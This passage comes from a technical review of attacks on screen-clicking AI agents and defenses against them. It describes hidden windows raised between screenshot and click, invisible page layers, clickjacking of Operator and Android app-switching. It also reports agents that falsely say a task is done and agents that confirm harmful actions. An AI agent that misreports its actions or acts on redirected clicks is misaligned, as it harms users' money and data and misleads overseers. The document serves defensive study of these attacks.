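BAMI only partly addresses the failures in this section. Its tests use standard screenshots, without zoom, restyling or an attacker. Enlarging the target should help when a page is zoomed out, but it helps less with relations between elements. When Jandial and colleagues cropped the screen tightly around the target and its neighbors, eight of their 12 models missed more often. BAMI's wider crops keep more of the surroundings, but its accuracy also fell when the crop kept less than 40% of the image.

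*GUI-Lens* points out that cropping around a first guess may also exclude the target if the guess is far off, and every later step then refines the wrong area. It goes back to a wider view when a crop misses the target. *MVP* examines several views in parallel and picks the point where their predictions cluster.

The second approach did better in a comparison on the ConClick model, which scores 66.0% with a single view. ZoomClick, which zooms in step by step, raised this to 66.9%, and MVP to 70.0%. ReClick, a method from the ConClick paper that compares up to four candidate clicks across different views, reached 72.4%.

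Combining predictions from several views should reduce changes in the predicted click caused by incidental layout details, because such errors are likely to differ between views. It would do little about a wrong element that looks like the right one in every view. An attacker could also test layouts against the whole procedure and keep only those for which the predictions from all views fall on the same wrong button.

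## Screens that change between the screenshot and the click

Comparing several views of a screenshot can correct a grounding error, but every view shows the screen at the same moment. If the screen changes before the click, the agent can click the wrong thing even if the model predicted the right point for the screenshot.

The check-to-use gap is the time between the screenshot, when the agent checks where things are, and the click, when it uses that information. The name comes from time of check to time of use (TOCTOU), an old problem in operating systems in which a program checks that a file is safe, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says programs can avoid this by keeping a direct reference to the file they checked instead of looking up its name again. An agent that clicks coordinates has no comparable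 reference to the element it saw in the screenshot.

### One action, second by second

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap on ten ordinary desktop tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu virtual machine. It ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds and averaged 6.51. In a separate test on a checkout page, the average gap was 4.06 seconds, and an attack went like this:

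- **0 seconds:** The agent's program takes a screenshot, which shows a "Place Order" button at (140, 247), and sends it to the model.
- **1 second:** While the model is still working, the attacker's program raises a hidden window over the button. The window offers to confirm a $9,999 transfer.
- **About 4 seconds:** The model has correctly located "Place Order". The agent's program clicks (140, 247) and hits the attacker's window.

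The agent then reports that it clicked "Place Order".

Most of the gap between the screenshot and the click is the model's computing time, so a faster agent shortens it. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) cut the response time of a 27-billion-parameter model by 85.5% with a more efficient control program, but their agent never succeeded when a task allowed only one second. Drawing a window takes tens of milliseconds, so an attacker would still have time to draw one before the click.

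### Windows that appear late

Xu tested three kinds of change: a visible overlay in three styles, a hidden window raised over the button, and an invisible layer inside the web page. Each appeared one second after the screenshot. The table shows how often the change captured the agent's click. Each percentage is based on 45 trials.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
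| Overlay, full screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlay, centered dialog | 0% | – | – |
| Overlay, corner banner | 0% | – | – |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The overlay covered the full screen but did not catch a click from Claude in 15 of 45 trials. Xu doesn't explain these misses, but each of the three tasks had 15 trials, so a single task may account for all of them. One task was to run a terminal command, which an agent can do by typing instead of clicking.

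The centered dialog captured no clicks but still stopped the task. In most trials, the agent reported that it couldn't proceed and didn't click. An agent working from the old screenshot would have clicked anyway, so it had presumably seen the dialog in a newer one. If so, these trials don't measure only the effect of the gap between screenshot and click. The corner banner was too far from the intended targets to capture any clicks.

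The raised window is cleaner evidence, because the first screenshot contains no trace of it. The attack had a 0% success rate on Qwen3.6-plus because Xu had placed the window where Claude usually clicks, and Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's lower edge. An attacker who knew where Qwen usually clicks could move the window there, so the 0% doesn't show that Qwen is safe.

Xu's attacker already has a program running in the user's account. Such a program can often read or delete the user's files directly, so the attacker may not need the agent.

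### A phone app that hands over the screen

Android isolates apps from one another, so an attacker gains much more from redirecting the agent's clicks. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an app that requests none of Android's dangerous permissions. It shows the agent a harmless button, waits for the screenshot, and then brings a different app to the front with a sensitive button at the same position, such as one that sends a text message. The agent then taps the sensitive button.

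Qian and colleagues measured gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in five open-source phone agents. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on these five and on a sixth agent, AppAgent. The attacker must first learn the button's position and the agent's usual delay on a similar phone, and the delays were stable enough for this. Qian and colleagues add that safety pauses built into an agent make the attack easier because they lengthen the gap.

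An incoming call can cause the same error without an attacker. In one example, the agent tries to send a message and answers the call instead.

### Web pages that change under the agent

In their browser study, Jiang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls only a web page. They tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites.

| Type of change | Example | Cases | Agents exposed |
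|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Every exposed agent failed in every case of that type, for a total of 125 failures in 140 combinations of agent and case. The test pages changed on a schedule designed to trigger the failure, so these counts don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

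Only layout changes redirect a click. When a ticket price rises after the screenshot, the agent still presses the button it meant to press, but the user's condition for buying no longer holds. Some errors caused by changing data are nearly unavoidable, because an agent that needs several seconds to report the price of Bitcoin will often report an old one.

The three agents that withstood the layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, act on page elements instead of coordinates. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases. In these tests, resistance to layout changes therefore seems to depend more on how an agent clicks than on what it reads.

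Ordinary websites make the same changes without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. The promotions on the eBay and Amazon homepages rotate, so a click meant for one can open the next. On other pages, a slow-loading ad pushes a product down and takes its place.

### Clickjacking an agent

Clickjacking, an older attack on people, places a harmless-looking button over or under a control that the victim can't see. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tried it on OpenAI's Operator in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. The user asked the agent to enter a blog and summarize the latest post. The page's "Enter the blog" button was exactly aligned with a hidden form from another site, so when the agent clicked the button, it submitted a simulated payment in a logged-in session without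 first asking for confirmation.

This is a single demonstration with no reported success rate, and Operator's developers have since added mitigations. Jones and colleagues reproduced the same classes of weakness in several other unnamed agents.

They attribute the result partly to the check-to-use gap, since the page may change after the agent has looked at it. But an invisible form wouldn't show in the screenshot even if it were already on the page. The same applies to Xu's invisible layer, which sent the order form to the attacker's address. Xu switched it on during the gap, but the screenshot would have looked identical if the layer had been active from the start. A faster agent would therefore be just as exposed to either attack.

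### A second look just before the click

Xu's defense runs in the code that sends the click, so it needs no change to the model:

1. It takes a fresh screenshot.
2. It cuts a patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the planned click from the old and new screenshots and calculates their structural similarity. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical patches. Below 0.92, the program aborts the click.
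3. It compares the rest of the screen and aborts if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably, meaning by more than 20 out of 255 in gray level.
4. It compares the lists of open windows and aborts if a new window's title contains a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning".
5. If no check has failed, it clicks.

With Claude, this defense stopped all 135 overlay attacks and all 45 attacks with the raised window. It did not abort any of the 30 harmless runs, and it added less than 0.1 seconds per action.

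The patch comparison can't detect changes far from the click, so it missed every corner banner and centered dialog. The whole-screen comparison caught those, and it would probably catch the raised window too. Xu says it would miss this window because the change stays inside the patch, but by the published coordinates, about 90 of the window's 210 pixels of width extend beyond it. The part outside the patch covers roughly 0.35% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, which is enough to trigger an abort.

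The window list check did not detect the raised window because that window already existed, hidden, when the agent took its first screenshot. A new window with a harmless-looking title would presumably evade the check too.

None of the checks can detect the invisible layer. The defense stopped it in one of 45 trials, and only because an unrelated browser animation had changed 0.4% of the screen.

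That accidental stop suggests a problem with false alarms. The 0.2% limit is about 4,150 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, or a square 64 pixels wide. A video or a rotating product picture would exceed it, so the agent might stop repeatedly on an ordinary shopping site. Xu set the limits on a quiet Ubuntu desktop, and 30 runs could pass without an abort even if the real false alarm rate were about 10%. The patch limit also has a small margin. Harmless patches scored at least 0.97, but some with the raised window scored as high as 0.89, just below the cutoff.

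Comparing summaries of the page is less sensitive to such movement than comparing pixels. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that records the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and focus before and after each action. Clocks and carousels don't affect this comparison. The agent uses it to tell whether a click had any effect. Relying on it before a click would be risky, because a carousel may move to another promotion without changing the summary, and the click would then open the wrong one.

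Checking what the click target looks like doesn't help if the screen has changed since the screenshot. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes as one of three causes of clicks on the wrong target. The paper's guardrail examines the area around the planned click, but Xu points out that it checks the screen as it was when the agent took the screenshot. It would therefore examine the harmless button that was there before the change.

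### Monitoring the page instead

Jiang and colleagues' program records changes to the page from the moment the agent observes it. It uses two standard browser functions, one for edits to the page's elements, attributes and text, and the other for changes in an element's size. Just before the click, the program checks the record. It clicks if the record is empty, and otherwise aborts and alerts the user.

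| | Fresh screenshot (Xu) | Page monitors (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Visible changes anywhere on the desktop | Recorded changes inside the web page |
| Attacks stopped | 180 of 180 with windows and overlays, 1 of 45 with the invisible layer | All 14 cases, with 10 runs each |
| False alarms | None in 30 harmless runs | No rate given, but harmless updates can cause pauses |
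| Added delay | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.05 seconds |

Jiang and colleagues tested the monitors on a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. Just warning the agent in its prompt that pages may change made no measurable difference.

The monitors leave about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds, and this remaining window lasts w seconds. An attacker who schedules one change in advance can hit the window with a probability of at most

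w / (b − a)

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the formula gives a success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. Attacks succeeded twice in 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and three times when it came at a random time. The measured rate may be lower because planning times are less regular than the formula assumes. An attacker could keep trying, but nearly every failed attempt would alert the user.

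The two remedies miss different changes. Page monitors can't detect a desktop notification or another program's window, and the screenshot check can't detect a change to where a form is sent. Page monitors might also miss an animation that moves a button without editing or resizing it, which a fresh screenshot would show. An agent that works in a browser on an ordinary desktop would benefit from using both, though it would also get false alarms from both.

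Neither would catch an invisible layer that was active before the first observation, because nothing changes afterward. Jones and colleagues recommend checking, at the moment of the click, that a button does what it appears to do. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a later check for payments. When a person approves a payment, the program records the recipient and the amount, then compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. This works no matter how the page has changed, but only for actions that have such values to compare.

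### Finding the element again

If an agent chooses an element instead of a point, its program can look the element up again when it clicks. If a banner loads and pushes a button down by 100 pixels, the lookup finds the button in its new place. If the button has disappeared, the action fails, which is usually better than clicking whatever replaced it.

A coordinate doesn't identify the element it was meant for, so although the program can detect that the screen has changed, it has to ground the target again to find it.

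*Hybrid Computer Use* has separate checks for actions that target an element and actions that target a coordinate. For an element, the program checks just before the input that the same element still exists, and it does not substitute another one with a similar name. For a coordinate, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. That would catch a new window on top, but would probably miss a banner that moves a button within the same page.

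The lookup helps only if it happens at the moment of the click. The phone agents Droidrun and AppAgent choose an element from a list but then tap the coordinates of its center. Qian and colleagues redirected their taps as reliably as those of agents that use coordinates throughout. An early set-of-mark agent for the OSWorld benchmark also converted the numbers of its marks into coordinates. Even in agents that look up the model's label at the click, as Han and colleagues describe, the program should confirm that the label still refers to the same element.

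Relying on the page's structure is also risky, because the structure can be out of date or contain false entries. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different output formats on pages whose structure contradicted the picture. The model followed the structure 11% of the time when it answered with a coordinate, 64% with an element's identifier, 90% with an index number and 98% with a text label. But when someone had added an element only to the structure, even the coordinate version acted on it in 84% of tests.

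### Recovering from harmless shifts

Outdated screen information also causes failures in everyday use. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen information that was outdated, nonexistent or not tied to the right live element. This category includes more than stale screenshots, so stale screenshots alone must account for a smaller share.

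Mismatched screenshot sizes also send correctly predicted clicks to the wrong place, but the error is consistent, whereas errors from a moving page vary from click to click. An early version of the *WebFovea* agent always clicked at three quarters of the intended coordinates.

Chen and Wang compared three responses to a detected change in simple test tasks without an attacker. The agent could keep its original click, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the decision and refresh only the click position or the code it was about to type. The table shows successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

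| Change while the model is working | Keep | Run again | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banner moves the button | 0 | – | 100 |
| The target jumps 96 pixels and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| The target drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The target drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A new login code replaces the old one | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again works if the screen stops changing, but it added up to 6.1 seconds of delay. At a movement speed of 2 pixels per second, that delay turned 100 successes into 100 failures. An agent that restarts after every change could therefore get stuck on a page that never stops moving, and an attacker could build such a page deliberately.

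Refreshing the position took about 0.001 seconds, but Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task. A general agent would need a quick way to recognize its target on any page. If it relied on appearance alone, an attacker could add a look-alike between the screenshot and the click, and the agent might click that instead. Refreshing the position also can't correct a decision that is no longer right. In a trading task where the signal reversed after two seconds, the agent had to decide again whether to buy or sell.

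## How one wrong click becomes a harmful action

Most experiments so far record only where a click landed, so they can't show how often a wrong click does damage. Damage can come from small errors that add up over a long task until the agent fails or does something the user didn't want. It can also come from a single click whose effect nobody can reverse, such as one that sends money.

### Errors that add up

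The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent clicks correctly with the same probability a at every step, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong click ruins the task. The probability of getting through n clicks is then

aⁿ

With 30 clicks, an accuracy of 99% per click gives 0.99³⁰, or 74%. An accuracy of 95% gives only 21%.

This is too pessimistic, because an agent that opens the wrong tab can often just open the right one next. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the probability becomes

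(1 − (1 − a)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that repairs half of its errors would finish 86% of the tasks at 99% accuracy and 47% at 95%.

Developers now train agents to notice and correct mistakes. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 22,625 computer tasks and did not require every action to be correct. A language model compared the screenshots before and after each action and flagged the mistakes. The agent wasn't trained to imitate the flagged steps, but it did learn from written reasoning at later steps that pointed out and corrected an earlier mistake.

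The steps aren't independent either. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* that many steps are routine and that errors concentrate at a few high-risk moments. This can make the result better or worse than the simple model predicts. At 95% accuracy, a 30-click task has 1.5 wrong clicks on average. If wrong clicks come in bursts of ten because the agent keeps repeating a click that failed, 85% of tasks have none. But if every task has three hard clicks that the agent gets right half the time and 27 that it never misses, average accuracy is still 95% and only 12.5% of tasks have no wrong clicks.

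### One click at the wrong moment

An attacker can do harm with a single wrong click, even if errors don't accumulate. Suppose an agent clicks correctly 99% of the time, and an attacker makes one click in every 30 always fail. Average accuracy falls to 95.7%, which looks like an ordinary difference between two models. But if the attacked click selects who receives a payment, every one of those tasks can send the money to the wrong account.

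A small shift can move a click onto a neighboring button. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a reply to an email and save it for review. On a 1440 by 900 screen, the email program has two buttons side by side, each 40 pixels high, with a 12-pixel gap between them. "Save draft" runs from 600 to 700 pixels across the screen, and "Send" runs from 712 to 812. A model that uses the 0 to 1000 scale should give a horizontal coordinate of 451, almost exactly the middle of "Save draft".

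| The model writes | The click lands at | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 451 | 649 pixels | The program saves the draft |
| 491 | 707 pixels | The click hits the gap and does nothing |
| 351 | 505 pixels | The click hits empty background |
| 551 | 793 pixels | The program sends the email |

Each wrong answer differs from the right one by a single digit, and a benchmark would count all three as the same kind of miss. Measuring the distance from the target doesn't help much in telling harmful clicks from harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues divide that distance by the target's size, and on their scale the harmless click at 505 pixels and the harmful one at 793 both score about 2.3. A click at the far left edge of the screen would score 10 and might do nothing.

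An unwanted draft can be deleted in a few seconds, but nobody can make a recipient forget an email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them. It gives a similar example, a public message that readers remember after its author deletes it. Recovery can also cause damage, as when restoring an old copy of a file erases a colleague's later work.

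That classification covers calls to software tools, which name the operation. A click consists only of coordinates, so a program would first have to find out what is at that point on the screen.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents treat "Confirm Delete" just like "Next" and require no more confidence to click it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. For example, if an agent sends an email at step 3 of 30, completing the other 27 steps correctly won't unsend it.

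### What agents do after a wrong click

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, tested several models on long desktop tasks and examined their failures. The agents often identified the right element, such as the "Save" button, but clicked an advertisement or another icon instead. The stray click sometimes covered the window the agent needed or took the focus away from it. Many agents then repeated the same wrong click several times in a row. The researchers don't report how often any of this happened, and the models were weak by current standards, with the best one finishing only 18% of the easiest tasks.

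Repeating a useless click wastes time but usually does little harm, and it is easy to spot. An error that looks like success is more dangerous. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, found that models sometimes clicked the right day number in the wrong month of a calendar. A booking form would probably accept that date, and every later step could proceed without an error.

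They also found that agents had no good way to explore safely when the interface behaved unexpectedly. A stuck agent that starts trying other buttons may click one whose effect is permanent.

Wei and colleagues describe the same two patterns, calling them progress stalls and silent semantic drift. In a stall, the agent repeats actions that have no effect. In a drift, each action looks reasonable, but the agent has already gone off course, for instance by opening the wrong page. Failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones with the model EvoCUA-8B, and 2.5 times as many with Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of that difference arises because a run that never finishes continues to the step limit, but a sizable share of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done.

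Every extra step is another chance to click something harmful, and *RealGUINoise* found that agents already behave less safely on disturbed screens.

### How often agents recover

The best measurements of recovery are in *CUA-Recovery* (October 2026). Hu, Li and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long tasks that span several applications. For each run, they found the mistake that caused the failure and the first step at which it became evident. The median delay between the two was 17 steps. Of the errors that became evident at all, 60% did so only at the last step.

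In one run, the user wanted his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, running the model Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway. The error became apparent at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

To measure recovery, the researchers replayed each failed run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. They then let the same agent continue for up to 100 more steps without telling it anything was wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six starting points. An agent counts as recovered if it completed the whole task in at least one of three attempts. The last column shows how often each agent completed tasks from a normal start, also with three attempts, on the benchmark that supplied the original tasks.

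| Agent | Noticed the error | Recovered fully | Completed from a normal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the others. Agents often identified a problem but left it in place or repaired only some of its consequences. OpenCUA-72B almost never recovered fully, even though it was trained on reasoning that corrects mistakes.

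These rates probably understate how well agents recover in general. Every case comes from a failed run, and the researchers defined the cause of failure as a mistake the agent did not undo. A wrong click that the agent fixed one step later would not have been included.

Errors in carrying out an action, which include bad clicks, caused only 19.1% of the failures. Errors of planning and perception caused 57.3%, and stopping at the wrong time caused 23.5%. Hu and colleagues note that execution errors show up in the next screenshot, whereas a wrong decision can stay hidden for a long time. An agent should therefore recover from a click on empty background more easily than the table suggests.

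A redirected click may be harder to recover from than an ordinary miss, because an attacker can choose an element that looks right. If the agent opens the page for a different lamp, the next screenshot still shows a lamp and an "Add to Cart" button, so nothing looks wrong. This would explain why WebMirage's success rate fell by only about three percentage points between the wrong choice and the completed task.

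Training improves recovery. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which an agent had eventually corrected an earlier mistake. The share of errors the model detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its success rate from a normal start rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of successful runs raised these only to 23.6% and 13.8%. Still, the fine-tuned model fully recovered from at most 4.7% of its base model's failures, and recovery training can't help after an irreversible action such as sending an email.

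### SafeGround: deciding when not to click

For irreversible actions, the agent has to catch the error before it clicks. One way is to estimate how sure the model is and hold back when it isn't. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, do this without access to the model's weights:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, which gives ten clicks.
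2. The program divides the screen into small squares, counts the clicks in each, drops squares with relatively few clicks and joins neighboring squares into regions. Each region's score S is the average share of the clicks per square.
3. It calculates an uncertainty score from how the clicks are spread over the regions.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out one of the ten clicks, chosen at random. Otherwise it declines to click or passes the question to a stronger model.

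The uncertainty score combines three measures:

U = 0.6 · (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + 0.2 · H + 0.2 · (1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁)

Here pᵢ is region i's share of the total score. H is the entropy of those shares, scaled from 0 when one region has the entire score to 1 when all regions have equal shares. S₁ and S₂ are the two highest scores.

In the email example, suppose seven of the ten clicks fall in one square on "Save draft" and three fall in one square on "Send". The first measure is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42, the entropy is 0.88, and the last measure is 1 − 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.43. The total is 0.51. If all ten clicks fell in the same square, the score would be about 0.02, because the formula sets the last measure to a minimum of 0.1 when there is only one region.

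The program sets the threshold using screens for which the correct answers are known. For each possible threshold, it counts how many clicks it would accept and how many of those are wrong, then calculates a plausible upper limit on the true error rate. For example, if 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the true rate could be as high as about 28%, with 95% confidence. The program picks the highest threshold that keeps this upper limit below the user's chosen risk level.

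The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong clicks among accepted clicks won't exceed a chosen level. The real guarantee may be a little weaker, because the bound applies to each threshold separately and the method picks the most permissive threshold that passes. In the experiments, the average error rate stayed below the chosen level for every model.

The limits were high. The researchers tested six models on ScreenSpot-Pro and passed the uncertain cases to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 53.28% when it answered every case itself. The table shows three of the six models, each at the risk level that gave the best overall accuracy.

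| Model | Accuracy alone | Risk level | Accuracy with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 34% | 58.66% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 38% | 54.70% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | 46% | 53.12% |

The strictest error limit in the published results still allows 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1 couldn't meet any limit below 46%, because too many of its wrong clicks looked as certain as its correct ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover Gemini's clicks, and the combination of Gemini and Holo1.5-7B was wrong 41% of the time overall.

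ScreenSpot-Pro is a hard benchmark and these are small models, so stricter limits should be possible on easier tasks or with larger models. GPT-6 Astra makes far fewer errors on the same benchmark without a threshold. But before an irreversible click, the agent would do better to stop and ask the user than to pass the question to another model that is often wrong.

### Comparing 27 measures of uncertainty

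Drawing ten samples is one way to estimate uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues compared 27 methods on four open models and four datasets. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong click as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

Methods that read the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, were the most reliable, scoring between about 0.76 and 0.89 on the open models. A method that worked well for a model on one dataset usually worked well for it on the others.

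Closed models don't expose their hidden states, so the researchers could test only eight methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. How these eight ranked on an open model barely predicted how they ranked on a closed one. The average correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

On ScreenSpot-v2, asking the model how confident it was gave a score of 0.966 for Gemini but only 0.524 for Claude. This may be because many of Claude's misses on this test seem to come from a mismatch in image size. The model can't detect this kind of error because it happens outside the model.

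A good uncertainty score doesn't necessarily show which errors are severe. On the open models, the best method for detecting wrong clicks was also the best for ranking them by how far they missed in only two of 16 cases. Neither measure reflects what the click does.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to give each click a margin of error, a circle large enough to contain the center of the correct element 90% of the time. For the open models, a circle of fixed size needed a radius of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. The centers of the two email buttons, save and send, are 112 pixels apart, so even the smallest of these circles would include both and couldn't show which one the agent is about to click.

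### Confident and wrong

SafeGround's guarantee assumes that future screens resemble the ones used to set the threshold. That assumption can fail even without an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage on Gemini's ScreenSpot-Pro clicks, the circles contained the target's center only 92.6% of the time. They suspect that the calibration screens differed from the test screens.

An attacker creates the mismatch deliberately by choosing a screen that the model gets wrong. SafeGround's experiments and the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues use only standard benchmark screenshots, so neither study shows how well uncertainty scores detect an attack. The results of the attacks give some indication.

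MissClick raises the probability of the digits the attacker wants, especially the leading ones, which is almost the same as making the model confident. If ten samples agree on the first two digits and differ only in the last, they spread over at most nine units, or 13 pixels on a screen 1440 pixels wide. SafeGround would probably treat them as one tight group and accept the click.

However, when the model generated its own answer, it wrote the attacker's leading digits less reliably than expected from the optimization, so some attacked screens would still produce scattered samples. A sampling check might catch an attack that barely succeeds, but an attacker who knew about it could keep optimizing until the samples agreed.

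Other attacks should be even harder to detect this way. VisualTrap trains the model to click its patch, so repeated samples would mostly agree. If the screen changes after the screenshot, the model can be both confident and correct about the image it received. Decoy icons may be easier to catch, because they often caused misses without drawing clicks to one place.

Even if the guarantee holds, it may not protect the user, because it limits the share of wrong clicks and a rare attack barely changes that share. If an attack causes one in every 1,000 accepted clicks to land on "Send", the error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. A user who has accepted a risk level of 34% would not notice that increase in the statistics.

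### A critic that inspects the click

A second model, called a critic, can check a proposed click before the program carries it out. Many earlier critics mostly read the agent's description of what it intended to do, so they miss errors where the description is right but the coordinates are wrong. *GUI-Perturbed* also observed this kind of error.

In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a critic that checks the coordinates of a proposed click. The program draws a marker on the screenshot at those coordinates. The critic, a model with 8 billion parameters, identifies the element under the marker, predicts what the click will do, and compares that with the user's instruction. The click goes ahead if the critic approves it; otherwise the critic explains the problem, and the agent gets one chance to revise the action. The researchers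 hid the agent's stated intent in nearly a third of the training examples so that the critic couldn't rely on it.

In the email example, the marker would sit on "Send" although the user asked for a draft, and the critic should object.

The full system also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. On a set of web tasks, the system raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 30.5% to 45.5%. Most of the gain came from the summary, which raised the rate to 42.9% on its own, compared with 35.1% for checking clicks alone. Critics without these features sometimes made the agent perform worse. With GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier critic trained for phone apps, the same agent's success rate fell to 22.1%.

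These are success rates on ordinary tasks. Evaluating the critic as a safety check would require measuring how many clicks on the wrong irreversible button it lets through. Lee and colleagues' main experiments don't isolate such clicks or include an attacker.

A critic should protect fairly well against pixel attacks, because an image optimized to mislead one model rarely steers an unrelated one. The protection would be weaker if the agent and the critic came from the same model family, and an attacker who knew both could optimize against both at once. A fake button whose appearance fools the agent may also fool the critic.

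Inspecting clicks raised the average time per step from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds, and the full system took 17.4 seconds. The added delay gives the screen more time to change, so the program would still need to compare the screenshot it inspected with a fresh one just before clicking.

Monitors that review the agent's progress afterward use less compute, but they can't stop an irreversible click. Wei and colleagues use one small model to detect when the agent is stuck and another to detect when it has completed a meaningful part of the task. Both read the agent's recent reasoning and actions instead of screenshots, and the second also reads the task description. A stronger model examines screenshots at those milestones, but by then the program would already have sent the email.

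### Asking the user first

A person can still stop a click that the automatic checks have missed, but only if the program requests confirmation before clicking. Google's safety system for Gemini, for example, can require the user's confirmation.

Whether a safety system catches a wrong click depends on what it examines. When an attack moves the click from "Save draft" to "Send", the agent's stated intent is still to save a draft, so a system that checks only the intent wouldn't prompt the user for confirmation. A system that looks up the element at the planned coordinates would find "Send" and could prompt the user before the agent clicks.

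*Can You Undo It?* describes a rule of this kind for tool calls. By default, the program asks the user before actions in three of the five recovery classes and leaves the rest to the user's existing rules. The paper warns against relying on reversibility alone, since an action that someone can compensate for later may do serious harm in the meantime. For example, a refund may arrive too late for someone who needed the money to pay rent.

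Applying the rule to clicks would require a reliable way to find out which element is under the pointer and what that element does. The page's code often provides this information, but not for an invisible layer or a button drawn inside an image. The request must also name the element, but one of the agents that Choi and colleagues attacked did not name it.

Many applications have built-in confirmation dialogs, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* suggests agents could use as a signal to take more care. After wrongly clicking "Delete", an agent would also have to click "Confirm" before anything was deleted. But an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake may click "Confirm" too.

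*SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact shown on the screen made the requested action harmful. When the fact was on a page the agent had to pass through, agents using a DeepSeek model always reached that page before the decision, but they still confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. These agents hadn't misclicked, so the rates don't carry over directly to attacks on grounding. They suggest, however, that the person should answer the final confirmation rather than the agent.
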